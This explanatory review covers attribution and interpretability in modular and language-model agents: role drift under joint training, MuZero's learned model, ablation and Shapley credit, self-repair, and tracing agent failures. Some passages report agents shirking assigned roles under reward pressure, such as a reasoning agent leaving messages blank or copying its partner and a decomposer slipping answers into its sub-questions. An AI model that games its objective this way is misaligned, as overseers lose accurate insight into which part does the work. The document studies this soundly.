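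The evidence for redirected learning is better in the retrieval pipeline. The reader's successive updates kept more of their common direction. With the weakest penalty, answers followed altered evidence 90% of the time instead of 75%, and final accuracy rose from 0.34 to 0.41, so enforcing a role need not reduce accuracy.

### When training preserves or creates roles

Modules can keep their assigned roles when specialisation helps the system earn its reward. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) compares a searcher and an answer generator that share one set of trained weights with a pair that has a separate set for each. The shared version did slightly better early in training, but the separate version later overtook it, which the paper attributes to growing specialisation.

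The task can also determine whether agents specialise. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) applies one training method to several games. In Cleanup, the agents took on different roles. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, the team earned a high reward without coordinating because each agent could complete the task alone. One agent chose to wait 72% of the time.

Sometimes the reward creates a division of labour that the designer did not specify. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), a language model learns to assign roles to copies of itself. During training on software tasks, the share of building roles fell by 25.8 percentage points, while lead roles rose by 11.5 points and verification roles by 13.5. These figures measure only which roles the model assigned, and a copy assigned to verification may do little verifying.

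Other details of training can undermine roles. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined a system in which a "meta-thinking" agent plans and a "reasoning" agent carries out the steps, in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*. Both agents use the same weights with different prompts. To measure an agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one of that agent's messages and recorded how much the predictions for the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but the reasoning agent's influence shrank during training. It often left its messages blank or copied the other agent, and accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.0% to 74.4%.

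Zhang and colleagues trace part of the unequal division of labour to a term in the training objective that divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns. If a two-turn and a four-turn solution earn the same reward, each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short one and 1/4 in the long one. Other things being equal, training then favours short exchanges, and an agent that adds nothing helps to keep them short. Removing the term reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The imbalance therefore depended on both how the algorithm distributed credit and what the system earned reward for.

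Even without training, a prompt can affect which agent does what. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) reports that every agent gave its own final answer in at most 12% of first rounds when the prompt described roles, and in at least 84.6% when those descriptions were deleted. The replacement prompt also asked every agent for its current best answer, so the missing descriptions may not explain the whole increase. Later training for the final result may still change the roles that a prompt establishes.

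### What MuZero's dynamics function learns

The same problem arises in reinforcement-learning agents without language models. MuZero's dynamics function is supposed to predict what an action leads to, but MuZero trains it only to support predictions of rewards, values and action probabilities. Schrittwieser and colleagues designed it this way, and suggest that the agent can learn whatever internal rules make its planning most accurate.

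The rules a dynamics function learns may differ from the real ones. Suppose two doors lead to different rooms, each with a reward of 1 and nothing else of value. A dynamics function that gives both rooms the same hidden state can still predict reward and value perfectly. If the reward in one room later rises to 5, the agent cannot use that hidden state to choose the better door. A model that is accurate enough for current values may therefore be unreliable for predicting what would happen if those values changed.

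In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested the learned model by comparing the total reward it predicted for different sequences of actions with the total in the real environment, giving later rewards less weight. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and Lunar Lander, where it lands a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout.

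Short predictions for the agent's own policy were accurate, but longer predictions had larger errors. Across all possible sequences of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games, errors tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Models saved at several points during training were each most accurate for the policy the agent had at that time. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when predicting the results of the better policies that the agents learned later.

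He and colleagues then tested how much planning the model could support by itself. They replaced the value estimates at the ends of the search with simulated random play and removed the learned action probabilities that normally guide the search. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, search with the learned model failed completely. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than with a perfect model. The action probabilities had kept the search near familiar actions, where the model was more accurate.

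This helps explain why Hamrick and colleagues gained so little by replacing the learned dynamics with the real simulator. They kept the learned policy and values, which could keep the search away from the model's worst errors. The dynamics function can therefore be good enough inside the original agent but fail when an engineer combines it with a planner that explores more widely.

These experiments do not establish that the training objective is the cause. A model trained to reconstruct every image might also be inaccurate about actions that the agent rarely tried, because it would have seen few examples of them. He and colleagues suspect that richer training signals would help the model generalise, but they did not compare such signals. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason to suspect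 the objective. They show that MuZero's usual training loss does not always lead to the correct model and value function, and they propose corrections.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, partly defend the learned model. They trained MuZero on five games with an extra network that turned hidden states back into pictures of the board or screen. The pictures became less accurate as the model predicted further ahead, especially in Atari games. In Gomoku, where a player wins by placing five stones in a row, the search continued past the end of the game and gave White a winning row after Black had won. The value estimates still favoured Black, and such estimates generally remained accurate for about ten steps after the end of a game.

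Planning can tolerate these errors because the search averages many value estimates. For example, if the true value is 0.5 and the estimates are 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4, the average is exactly right. Averaging reduced the error considerably in Go. It made little difference in Pong, but the errors there stayed within a limited range. Averaging did not prevent performance from declining in Breakout and Ms. Pacman when the search used thousands of simulations.

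Guei and colleagues explain how MuZero can play well with an inaccurate model, but they give no reason to treat the dynamics function as a faithful account of the rules. In the Gomoku example, the function preserved the right value through a sequence of impossible moves. An engineer who inspected only the value would think the prediction was sound, even though the board would suggest it had failed.

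### Whether drift needs correcting

Keeping modules to their assigned roles sometimes helps an agent with unfamiliar tasks, but not always. When Subramanian and colleagues tested their image models on new combinations of modules, the model whose modules were least faithful to their roles tended to generalise best. This gives some support to the view that if an agent only has to get the right result, it may not matter which module produces it. In a similar system that answers questions about text, though, training modules on their intended outputs raised the score on new kinds of question from 32.3 to 78.3.

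Drift matters more when conditions change or the system needs repair. A reader that ignores its retrieved passages may give outdated answers after an engineer updates the database. In the decomposition pipeline, an engineer could replace the solver with a better one and see little improvement, because the decomposer had already supplied many of the answers. The engineer would learn little from this about how much a better solver could contribute if the decomposer only broke problems into parts.

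Role Anchor can preserve a role only as well as the original prompt expressed it. Before training, Cao and colleagues checked that each role prompt had a useful effect, but the effects were small. The reader followed altered evidence 65.9% of the time with its role prompt and 58.0% with the neutral one. Answers appeared in 13% of the decomposer's sub-questions with its role prompt and 21% with the neutral one. Both of the decomposer's prompts included instructions to break up the question and use symbols such as #1, so Role Anchor's penalty mainly preserved the effect of the role prompt's added examples and its warning against writing answers, not the whole role of decomposing.

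The anchor also preserves faults present at the start. About 14% of the anchored decomposer's sub-questions still contained answers. An engineer might do better to restrict what a module receives, as Subramanian and colleagues did with their counting module. For example, if the decomposer could not see the passages, it could not copy answers from them, though it might write worse sub-questions or take answers from its memory instead.

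The Role Anchor experiments are also small, with three training runs per condition and tests of 176 questions for the retrieval pipeline and 200 for the other. The 6.7-point drop in the retrieval pipeline amounts to about 12 questions per run. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and the solver was 14 times smaller than the decomposer. Larger models may drift less if every module can do its own job, or more if each can easily do the others' jobs. Repeating the decomposition experiment with a solver as capable as the decomposer would help separate the effect of the reward from the effect of a weak partner.

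## What removing or replacing a component measures

Removing or replacing a component can give a wrong idea of what it contributes, even when every component does its intended job, because the result also depends on what takes the component's place and how the rest of the system responds.

### What takes the component's place

Suppose a language model judges whether statements are true, and one of its neurons has an activity of 6 for "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and 2 for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". To find out what the neuron does for the Paris statement, researchers can replace the 6 in several ways:

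| Method | Replacement | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The neuron's signal with no signal |
| Mean ablation | The average over many inputs, say 5 | This input with an average one |
| Resample ablation | The activity for a randomly chosen input | This input with a random one |
| Activation patching | The activity for a chosen input, here 2 for Rome | This input with the chosen one |

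*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) treats resample ablation as a form of activation patching, since both copy a component's output from another run of the model.

Patching from the Rome statement tests only what differs between the two statements. Another neuron might have an activity of 6 for both, perhaps because it signals that a true-or-false answer is required. Patching it would leave its activity at 6 and have no effect, even if the model could not answer without it. Zero ablation would show that the model's answer depends on this neuron, but not whether the neuron carries information about truth.

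The choice of replacement can reverse a conclusion. In the refused gamble, correcting agent 1's prediction made the agent accept. Zero-ablating the same prediction would have lowered the gamble's score to 0, and the agent would still have declined, wrongly suggesting that the prediction made no difference.

Researchers also have to decide whether to let other components respond to the change. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a component's total effect, which includes all downstream changes, from its direct effect, which is what remains when researchers hold all other components at their original values. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect.

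### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long used brain damage to infer how the mind is organised. If a patient fails task 1 but can still do task 2, task 1 may be harder. That explanation is less likely when damage to area A impairs only task 1 and damage to area B impairs only task 2, a pattern called a double dissociation. *Vocabulary and the Brain* (2016) describes people with one kind of lesion who can speak but not sing, and people with another who can sing but not speak. It treats double dissociations as a general sign of "modular, independent systems".

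But a double dissociation does not prove that two tasks use separate parts. Suppose two groups of neurons both support two tasks, and a task succeeds if its total support is at least 5:

| Task | Support from A | Support from B | Result without A | Result without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 4, fails | 6, succeeds |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 6, succeeds | 4, fails |

This is a perfect double dissociation, even though both groups contribute to both tasks. Pass-or-fail scoring doesn't show that removing either group also removes 40% of the support for the task that still passes.

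Networks can also produce double dissociations when their neurons do not form separate groups. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They compared responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus with reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In one type of network, only 30% of the neurons specialised in either task. Removing neurons according to the task they served also damaged the other task, so the index of double dissociation was 0.00. When the researchers instead removed directions in the network's activity, which are patterns across many neurons, the index rose to 0.37, and to 0.47 when the directions did not have to be at right angles to each other.

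Silencing one neuron can disrupt two tasks even when the quantities they need can be removed separately. Suppose task 1 needs a quantity p, task 2 needs a quantity q, and two neurons have activities of p + q and p − q. Half the sum of the activities is p, and half their difference is q. If p = 3 and q = 1, the activities are 4 and 2. Silencing either neuron gives the wrong value for both quantities. Setting only p to zero changes the activities to 1 and −1, and half their difference is still 1, the correct value of q.

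Saha and colleagues conclude that the network is modular in a way that examining single neurons does not reveal. However, they searched for directions that separated the tasks, so their result may show only that the tasks can be disrupted separately. They tested the directions on new data, so the separation is unlikely to be a coincidence, but whether to call the directions modules is partly a matter of definition.

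Most tasks require an agent both to predict outcomes and to value them, so separating its tasks does not separate these roles. A double dissociation between the roles would need tests that target each one. For example, researchers could test prediction by changing where an action leads, and test valuation by devaluing an outcome.

### Components that interact

Removing components one at a time can fail altogether when they interact. Suppose A and B together produce a behaviour worth 1, and the agent without either is worth 0:

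| How they produce it | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Each supplies half | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |

The interaction is the loss from removing both components minus the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. In the top row, neither component appears to matter when removed alone. In the middle row, each appears responsible for the whole loss. The separate losses add up to the loss from removing both only in the bottom row.

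*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a real case of redundancy in GPT-2-small. Given the text "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The paper measures the model's preference as the difference between the two names' logits, which are the scores the model gives possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. Three attention heads help write "Mary" to the output, but removing all three changes the difference by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

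To find such backups, Gong and colleagues remove each candidate twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them, and measure how much the damage grows. In the top row of the table, the damage from removing B is 0 while A is present and 1 after A is removed. Removing an irrelevant component does no damage in either case. They prove that measurements of single components in the intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

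Their method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, no better than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general. An engineer has to know the main heads before using this method. Bushnaq and colleagues' adversarial ablations do not require this knowledge, because they search for damaging combinations.

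### Dividing credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, gives each component a single share of the credit that takes every combination into account. Imagine adding the components to an empty system one at a time, in every possible order. A component's Shapley value is the average improvement when its turn comes. If N is the set of components and v(S) is the system's performance with only those in S, the value for component i is

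φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the components in S come before i.

Two components can be added in two orders. If either is enough, A adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, for an average of ½. If both are needed, A adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so the average is also ½. B gets the same value in each case.

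The values add up to the whole, while the losses from single removals add up to 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. But an engineer who knows only that each component has a value of ½ cannot tell whether the agent would work perfectly or fail completely without A. The interaction in the table distinguishes the two cases.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, applied Shapley values to agents built from language models. Their benchmark, CapaBench, divides an agent into modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. At first, a small model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, runs all four. The researchers then substitute another model in each of the 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations of modules and measure how well the agent performs. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the substitute, some of the values were:

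| Tasks | Planning | Reasoning | Action | Reflection | Performance before and after replacing all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.038 | 0.131 | 0.442 | 0.042 | 18.0% and 83.4% |
| Operating system | 0.078 | 0.458 | 0.071 | −0.008 | 1.0% and 60.8% |
| Robot cooperation | 0.114 | 0.388 | 0.319 | 0.017 | 8.9% and 92.6% |

The values in each row add up to the gain, apart from rounding. Most of the gain is attributed to the action module in mathematics and to the reasoning module in the operating-system tasks.

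The algebra results show why it matters to test modules in combination. The agent solved 21.6% of the problems when every module used the small model. It solved 18.4% when only the planner used Claude, 63.2% when the planner and action module did, and 78.0% when the planner, action module and reasoning module all did. Testing the planner change alone would have suggested that it was slightly harmful, although its average contribution across all the mathematics problems was slightly positive.

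These values measure the benefit of replacing one model with another, which may differ greatly from what a module contributes. If both models planned equally well, planning would get a value of 0 even if the agent could do nothing without a plan. This may partly explain the low values for reflection. The values changed when Yang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the default instead. In the robot tasks, 92% of pairs of substitute models kept the same order for reasoning, but only 58% did for reflection, and chance would give about 50%.

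The values are also an imperfect guide to which modules will work well together. Yang and colleagues used them to build agents from the best modules of different models. These agents beat every single-model agent on four of the seven groups of tasks and equalled the best on two. But in mathematics, the mixed agent scored 83.8%, below the 86.6% scored by an agent that used Qwen2.5-32B throughout.

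The measured value of a module may differ from the value of the role it is named for. If a planner writes answers that the reasoning module should find, as Cao and colleagues' decomposer did, those answers count towards the planner's measured value. A stronger action module may compensate for a bad plan, so a large gain from replacing the old module does not show that the old module caused the failures.

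### Networks that seem to repair themselves

The backup heads in GPT-2-small are an example of self-repair, in which later components seem to compensate for one that has been removed. When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model as it recalled facts, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

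When a layer that supports an answer in the intact network is ablated, later layers can support the answer instead. McGrath and colleagues pointed out that this makes attribution difficult, because either the ablated layer or the later layers could be considered responsible for the answer.

Rushing and Nanda then ablated single attention heads in several models on ordinary text. To measure how much the rest of the network compensated, they subtracted the change in the head's direct effect from the change in the output. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the compensation is 0.3. This amount varied widely from one text to another and was sometimes greater than the head's original effect.

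Part of this compensation came from normalisation, which rescales the network's activity to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the total activity smaller, so rescaling amplifies the rest. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this offset around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they consider the figure rough. Zero ablation could disturb the scale so much that removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

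Rushing and Nanda found neurons that partly cancel what an earlier head contributes. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The neuron has only stopped cancelling a signal that is no longer there, although it seems to have repaired 0.7 of the loss. Rushing and Nanda still doubted that self-repair has a single clear explanation, because it was so irregular.

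### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that appear to compensate for an ablated component were already responding to its signal in the intact network. In their view, the ablation only changes how much of that signal they receive.

They tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on statements like the ones about the Eiffel Tower. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the model's preference for the correct verdict. Let a be a core neuron's activity for a statement, a′ its activity for the partner, and m the midpoint between them. If researchers replace the activity with v, the dose is

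λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′).

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 sets the neuron to its value for the partner statement. For the Paris statement, a = 6, a′ = 2 and m = 4, so λ = (v − 4)/2. Mean ablation with v = 5 gives a dose of 0.5, so half of the signal about truth remains. Zero ablation gives a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron past its value for the false statement, so researchers who thought they had silenced the neuron would have reversed its signal and doubled it.

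The dose can also vary greatly across pairs of statements, because the same replacement produces a large dose when a and a′ are close together. In the experiments, mean ablation produced doses of up to 5.1 in magnitude. This may explain some of the irregularity that earlier researchers saw.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured what later components contribute to the verdict at each dose. A component's contribution E is how much the preference for the correct verdict falls when researchers give that component the value it has for the partner statement. According to their law,

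E = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the core and γ is a fixed slope. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, which opposes the core's signal, and one with a positive slope is a relay, which passes it on.

Take a counterweight with own = 1 and γ = −3:

| Dose | Contribution |
|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| ½ | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 + 3 = 4 |

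As the dose falls from 1 (the intact model) to 0, the component's contribution rises from −2 to +1 with a constant slope of −3. Measuring only those two doses would make it look as if the component had switched from opposing the verdict to supporting it. A component that really switched on would stay at −2 until the core's signal had weakened past some threshold, and then rise. Researchers need intermediate doses to tell the two apart, because both can give the same results at doses of 1 and 0.

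### How well the law holds

The researchers selected components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. Of the 81 that come after the core, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. The proportions might differ among components chosen another way. Ahmad and colleagues describe all 68 as following the law, but a component that switched on at a threshold could also have a non-zero slope.

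The researchers got better evidence by fitting each line to measurements at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then testing its predictions at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the component's range of responses, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. In the worked case, a component that stayed at −2 until the dose fell below ½ would miss the predicted −0.5 by 1.5, or 25% of its range from −2 to 4. The results therefore count against abrupt switching in most of these components. As Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, the response could still be gently curved, because the new doses lie between the fitted ones. The law fails beyond a dose of −1, where the response levels off.

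The slopes also seem to reflect the network's fixed wiring. The more closely a component's input weights matched the core's output weights, the larger its slope tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. The weights did not predict the slope's sign, and they were just as closely related to the component's effect in the intact model. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses checked, much less than in the earlier work.

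The law held less uniformly on the task with Mary and John. In GPT-2-small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed it. All seven were counterweights, including five that earlier researchers had labelled as backups. The head with by far the largest slope, −0.89, was already known to suppress whichever name the model is about to produce. Of the other three heads, two barely responded and one had a curved response. The curve became almost straight when the researchers also controlled the suppressing head, which suggests that the core's signal had reached the third head through the suppressing one.

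### What this changes for attribution

The dose account helps to answer McGrath and colleagues' question about responsibility. Suppose the core in the worked case directly adds 5 to the preference for the correct verdict, and the counterweight is the only other component involved. In the intact model the counterweight subtracts 2, so the preference is 3. At a dose of 0 the core adds nothing and the counterweight adds 1, so the preference is 1 and the ablation has lowered it by only 2. The core's direct effect is 5 and its total effect is 2, and both are correct measures of the core. The counterweight raises the preference after the ablation, but it lowered the preference in the intact model, so none of the original answer should be credited to it.

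A component can also look dormant without being switched off. If own = 3 and γ = −3, it contributes 0 in the intact model and 3 at a dose of 0. It then behaves like one of the backups that Gong and colleagues looked for, although it responds to the core in the same way at every dose. Their method can find such a component but cannot distinguish it from one that starts to respond only after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues accept that components of the second kind may exist.

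In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2-small, the heads known to suppress the answer account for only part of self-repair. When ten heads that retrieve the correct name were removed, the rest of the network restored 0.97 of the lost logit difference (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*). The known suppressing heads supplied 0.32 by opposing the answer less, other components supplied 0.51, and normalisation accounted for most of the remainder. The 0.51 is only the sum of those other components' changes, so it may come from unidentified suppressing components that opposed the answer less, from components that became active after the removal, or from both.

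Self-repair can also make equally strong components look more or less important in different models. Gupta and colleagues removed enough retrieval heads from each of several models to directly reduce its preference for the correct name by 0.5 logits. In a model with 410 million parameters, the remaining components compensated by about 0.55 logits, leaving the preference slightly stronger than before. In a model with 12 billion parameters, the preference was still 0.38 logits weaker after compensation. Someone who relied on ablation would conclude that these heads were useless in the small model and important in the large one.

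The large model still had protective responses. In a related test, the model's loss grew by about 0.30 when Gupta and colleagues stopped selected heads from responding to the ablation. They suggest that opposing changes elsewhere in the model may cancel much of the benefit of these responses, but have not tested this.

It is also unclear why networks develop counterweights, since nobody ablates their components in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally disrupts a component, which would favour networks that can cope with the loss. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some models build up too strong a preference for the answer in their middle layers, and that later heads correct it. In the models they followed through training, the excessive preference and its suppression tended to develop together, but that does not show that one caused the other.

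All the self-repair experiments measured a language model's next token. An agent acts repeatedly, so an ablation that changes one action may also change the situations the agent faces afterwards. The agent's final score then reflects both what the component did and where the changed action led. Researchers can avoid this by restarting the agent from a recorded situation and comparing only its next action, but this misses failures that develop over several steps.

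## Tracing failures in language-model agents

An agent built from a language model may take dozens of steps before anyone notices a failure, and each step changes what the model reads next. Some agents are pipelines, in which separate calls to a model restate the user's request, make a plan, choose a tool and write the reply. An engineer can overwrite the text passed between these calls and run the rest of the pipeline again. In other agents, one model does all of these jobs in a loop, reading a growing record of its actions and their results before each new action. An engineer can edit this record, but everything between reading it and choosing the next action happens inside one network.

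### Replacing one module's output in a pipeline

In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) studied a pipeline that handles requests to an online shop, such as cancelling an order or exchanging an item. A query rewriter restates the request, a planner works out what the customer wants, a router chooses a tool and its arguments, and a response generator writes the reply. In the main experiment, all four modules were calls to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with different prompts.

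To locate the source of failures, they replaced one module's output with that of an oracle, a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) whose answers they treated as correct, and ran the later modules again. Yang and colleagues had replaced the model inside a module, but here only the module's output changes. Another model compared each module's output with the oracle's and gave it a severity s from 0, for no error, to 0.99. The failure index adds up the four modules' errors:

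F = −Σ ln(1 − sᵢ).

A module's causal contribution is how much F falls when the oracle's output replaces its own. Over 500 tasks, the average contribution was 1.018 for the router, 0.817 for the planner, 0.589 for the response generator and 0.357 for the query rewriter. The router also had the largest average contribution when Llama 4 Scout or Qwen3-32b ran the pipeline, and in a smaller set of airline tasks.

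Part of each module's contribution comes from its own score, because F includes the severity of the module being replaced. Suppose the severities are 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4 in pipeline order, so F = 0.22 + 0.36 + 1.61 + 0.51 = 2.70. Replacing the router's output with the oracle's reduces the router's severity from 0.8 to 0. If the better choice of tool also reduces the response generator's severity to 0.2, F falls to 0.80 and the router's contribution is 1.90. Of this, 1.61 is the router's own score and 0.29 is its effect on the reply. The response generator comes last, so its contribution of 0.589 can only be its own score. A module with a large contribution may therefore make serious mistakes that do little harm later in the pipeline.

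### The module to blame and the module to repair

An engineer might expect the router to be the best module to fix. Yoon and Kim tested this by adding five corrections to a module's prompt, each with an input, the module's wrong output and the oracle's output. They chose the cases with the most severe errors, left the instructions unchanged, and tried each module in turn on new tasks. The table shows the change in F, where a negative number is an improvement:

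| Model in the pipeline | Corrections at the query rewriter | Corrections at the router | Oracle's output at the router |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.191 | +0.243 | −2.007 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.402 | −0.013 | −1.795 |
| Qwen3-32b | −0.659 | +0.683 | not tested |

Corrections at the router made two of the three agents worse and barely changed the third. Corrections at the query rewriter, which had the smallest causal contribution, gave better results with every model.

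The evidence for a difference between the two modules is stronger than the evidence that correcting the query rewriter helps. With GPT-4o mini, the difference was statistically significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons (p = 0.008), but the improvement from correcting the query rewriter was not (p = 0.086). With Llama 4 Scout, even the difference was not significant. The Qwen test had only 49 tasks, while the others had 111, and it used corrections taken from GPT-4o mini's mistakes.

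Yoon and Kim attribute the harm to co-adaptation, in which later modules come to rely on the usual output of earlier ones, including its errors. For example, the router often gives an item's name where the shop's system needs a catalogue number. If the response generator works well with names, a router that switches to numbers might make the replies worse. Wu, Guo and colleagues had already shown in *Fixes That Fail* (2021) that improving one model can make a system of several models worse, even after engineers retrain the models that depend on it.

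As evidence, Yoon and Kim calculated a co-adaptation rate for each agent before testing any corrections. It was 98.2% for GPT-4o mini and 96.0% for Qwen3-32b, the two agents that the router corrections harmed, and 0% for Llama 4 Scout. Three agents are too few to establish a trend, and the rate does not directly measure co-adaptation. To calculate it, the researchers gave the pipeline the oracle's rewritten query and plan, and counted the tasks in which F was lower when the router could respond to this new input than when its old output stayed fixed. A high rate therefore shows that the router benefits from better input, but not that the response generator depends on the router's mistakes.

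The other results also fit co-adaptation poorly. Co-adaptation is supposed to explain why a better router can make a pipeline worse, but the corrections made the router itself worse. The share of tasks in which it chose the right tool fell from 37.8% to 33.3% with GPT-4o mini, and from 44.9% to 24.5% with Qwen3-32b. If later modules depended on the router's errors, the oracle's flawless output should also have disrupted them, but F fell sharply. Part of that fall comes from the router's own severity dropping to 0, so the gain for the customer may be much smaller. The modules also had not trained together, unlike those whose roles drifted in Cao and colleagues' experiments, so it is unclear how the response generator could have adapted to the router's errors.

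The choice of corrections may be a simpler explanation. All five concerned wrong tools, yet the router had chosen the wrong tool only 12 times in the 500 tasks they came from. They may have taught it to avoid a mistake that was rare in those tasks. The new tasks were different, and the router chose the wrong tool in most of them. Rewriting the router's instructions or running it on a stronger model changed F very little, which suggests that the corrections themselves caused the harm. Repeating the test with corrections of typical mistakes instead of the most severe ones would help decide between the explanations.

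Identifying the module that caused a failure and choosing which module to repair require different experiments. Oracle replacement estimates what would happen if a module's output were correct. An engineer cannot install the oracle in a working agent, so has to try a new prompt, model or set of examples and test its effect on the whole pipeline. Yoon and Kim tested only the first action in each conversation, so their results do not show how a repair affects later steps.

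### What changes when one model does everything

When one model fills every role, researchers have to look for mechanisms inside the network. In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues identify three assumptions that underlie the usual methods and that agents tend to violate.

The methods assume that a few components and positions in the text account for the behaviour within a single step. They also assume a stable input distribution. To study grammar, for example, researchers can compare "The keys to the cabinet are" with "The key to the cabinet is", which differ in only one respect. An agent reads a different page and a longer record at every step, so its steps rarely form such pairs. A failure may also appear several steps after the decision that caused it.

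An agent's success depends on its environment as well as the model's computation, which violates the remaining assumption that the model is a closed system. A web agent can do exactly the same computation on two days and succeed on only one of them because the website has changed. Analysing the network alone could not explain the difference.

These problems are less serious for what Aghzal and colleagues call surface-level failures, such as leaving out a bracket in a command. They matter more for trajectory-level failures, in which each action may be well formed but the agent follows the wrong course. In one example, a user asks for a footballer's statistics from ESPN and the agent looks them up on Wikipedia.

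### A web agent that invents page elements

The same researchers tested the methods on one kind of failure in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026). They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 300 tasks on live websites. At each step the model received a list of the actions available on the page and had to choose one. It took 2,071 actions, of which 32.6% were hallucinated, meaning they were not on the list. For example, when the model was asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that the page did not have, although it could have clicked "Shop".

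The researchers looked for a responsible component by disturbing parts of the network one at a time during valid actions. They amplified each feed-forward layer tenfold and added noise to each attention head. Most of these changes had little effect. Some produced invalid actions, but these were often meaningless strings of characters, unlike the plausible but nonexistent search boxes in the model's natural failures. Therefore, even when disturbing a component makes a valid action invalid, this does not show that the component causes the natural failures.

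They then changed groups of components together. The best combination tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the output of three feed-forward layers. It fixed 8.9% of the hallucinated actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. If those rates held, it would fix 29 and break 16 of every 1,000 actions.

A different intervention worked much better. The researchers trained linear probes to predict from the network's activity whether an action would be hallucinated, then pushed the activity in the direction that a probe associated with valid actions. A probe from layer 17, applied where the model begins to name the page element, fixed 85.4% of hallucinated actions and broke 7.0% of valid ones. That would mean about 278 fixed and 47 broken per 1,000 actions. Judging by the percentages, however, the test included only about 41 hallucinated and 129 valid actions, and this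 was one of the best results among 30 combinations of layer, position and strength. Doubling the strength fixed nothing and broke 97% of the valid actions.

The direction the probe found was also partly specific to how the prompt formatted the list. When the researchers replaced the structured data format with a numbered list, the same intervention fixed only 58.1%.

### Distributed computation or weak tools

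Aghzal and colleagues conclude that many components produce the hallucinations together, so no method that credits one component at a time can explain them. The small effects of single components support this, but could also mean that the tools are too crude. Tripling an attention head's output amplifies everything it carries, including signals unrelated to the failure. Bushnaq and colleagues found that a computation can span several heads and that a head can take part in several computations, so a whole head may be the wrong thing to amplify.

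The success of steering also shows that a change at one layer and one position can control most of these failures, at least with the original format, but the failures may not start there. Many earlier components may contribute to a signal that passes through that point, or the intervention may override a mistake made elsewhere by strengthening the tendency to copy from the list. The query rewriter's corrections in the shop pipeline may likewise have worked without fixing the original fault.

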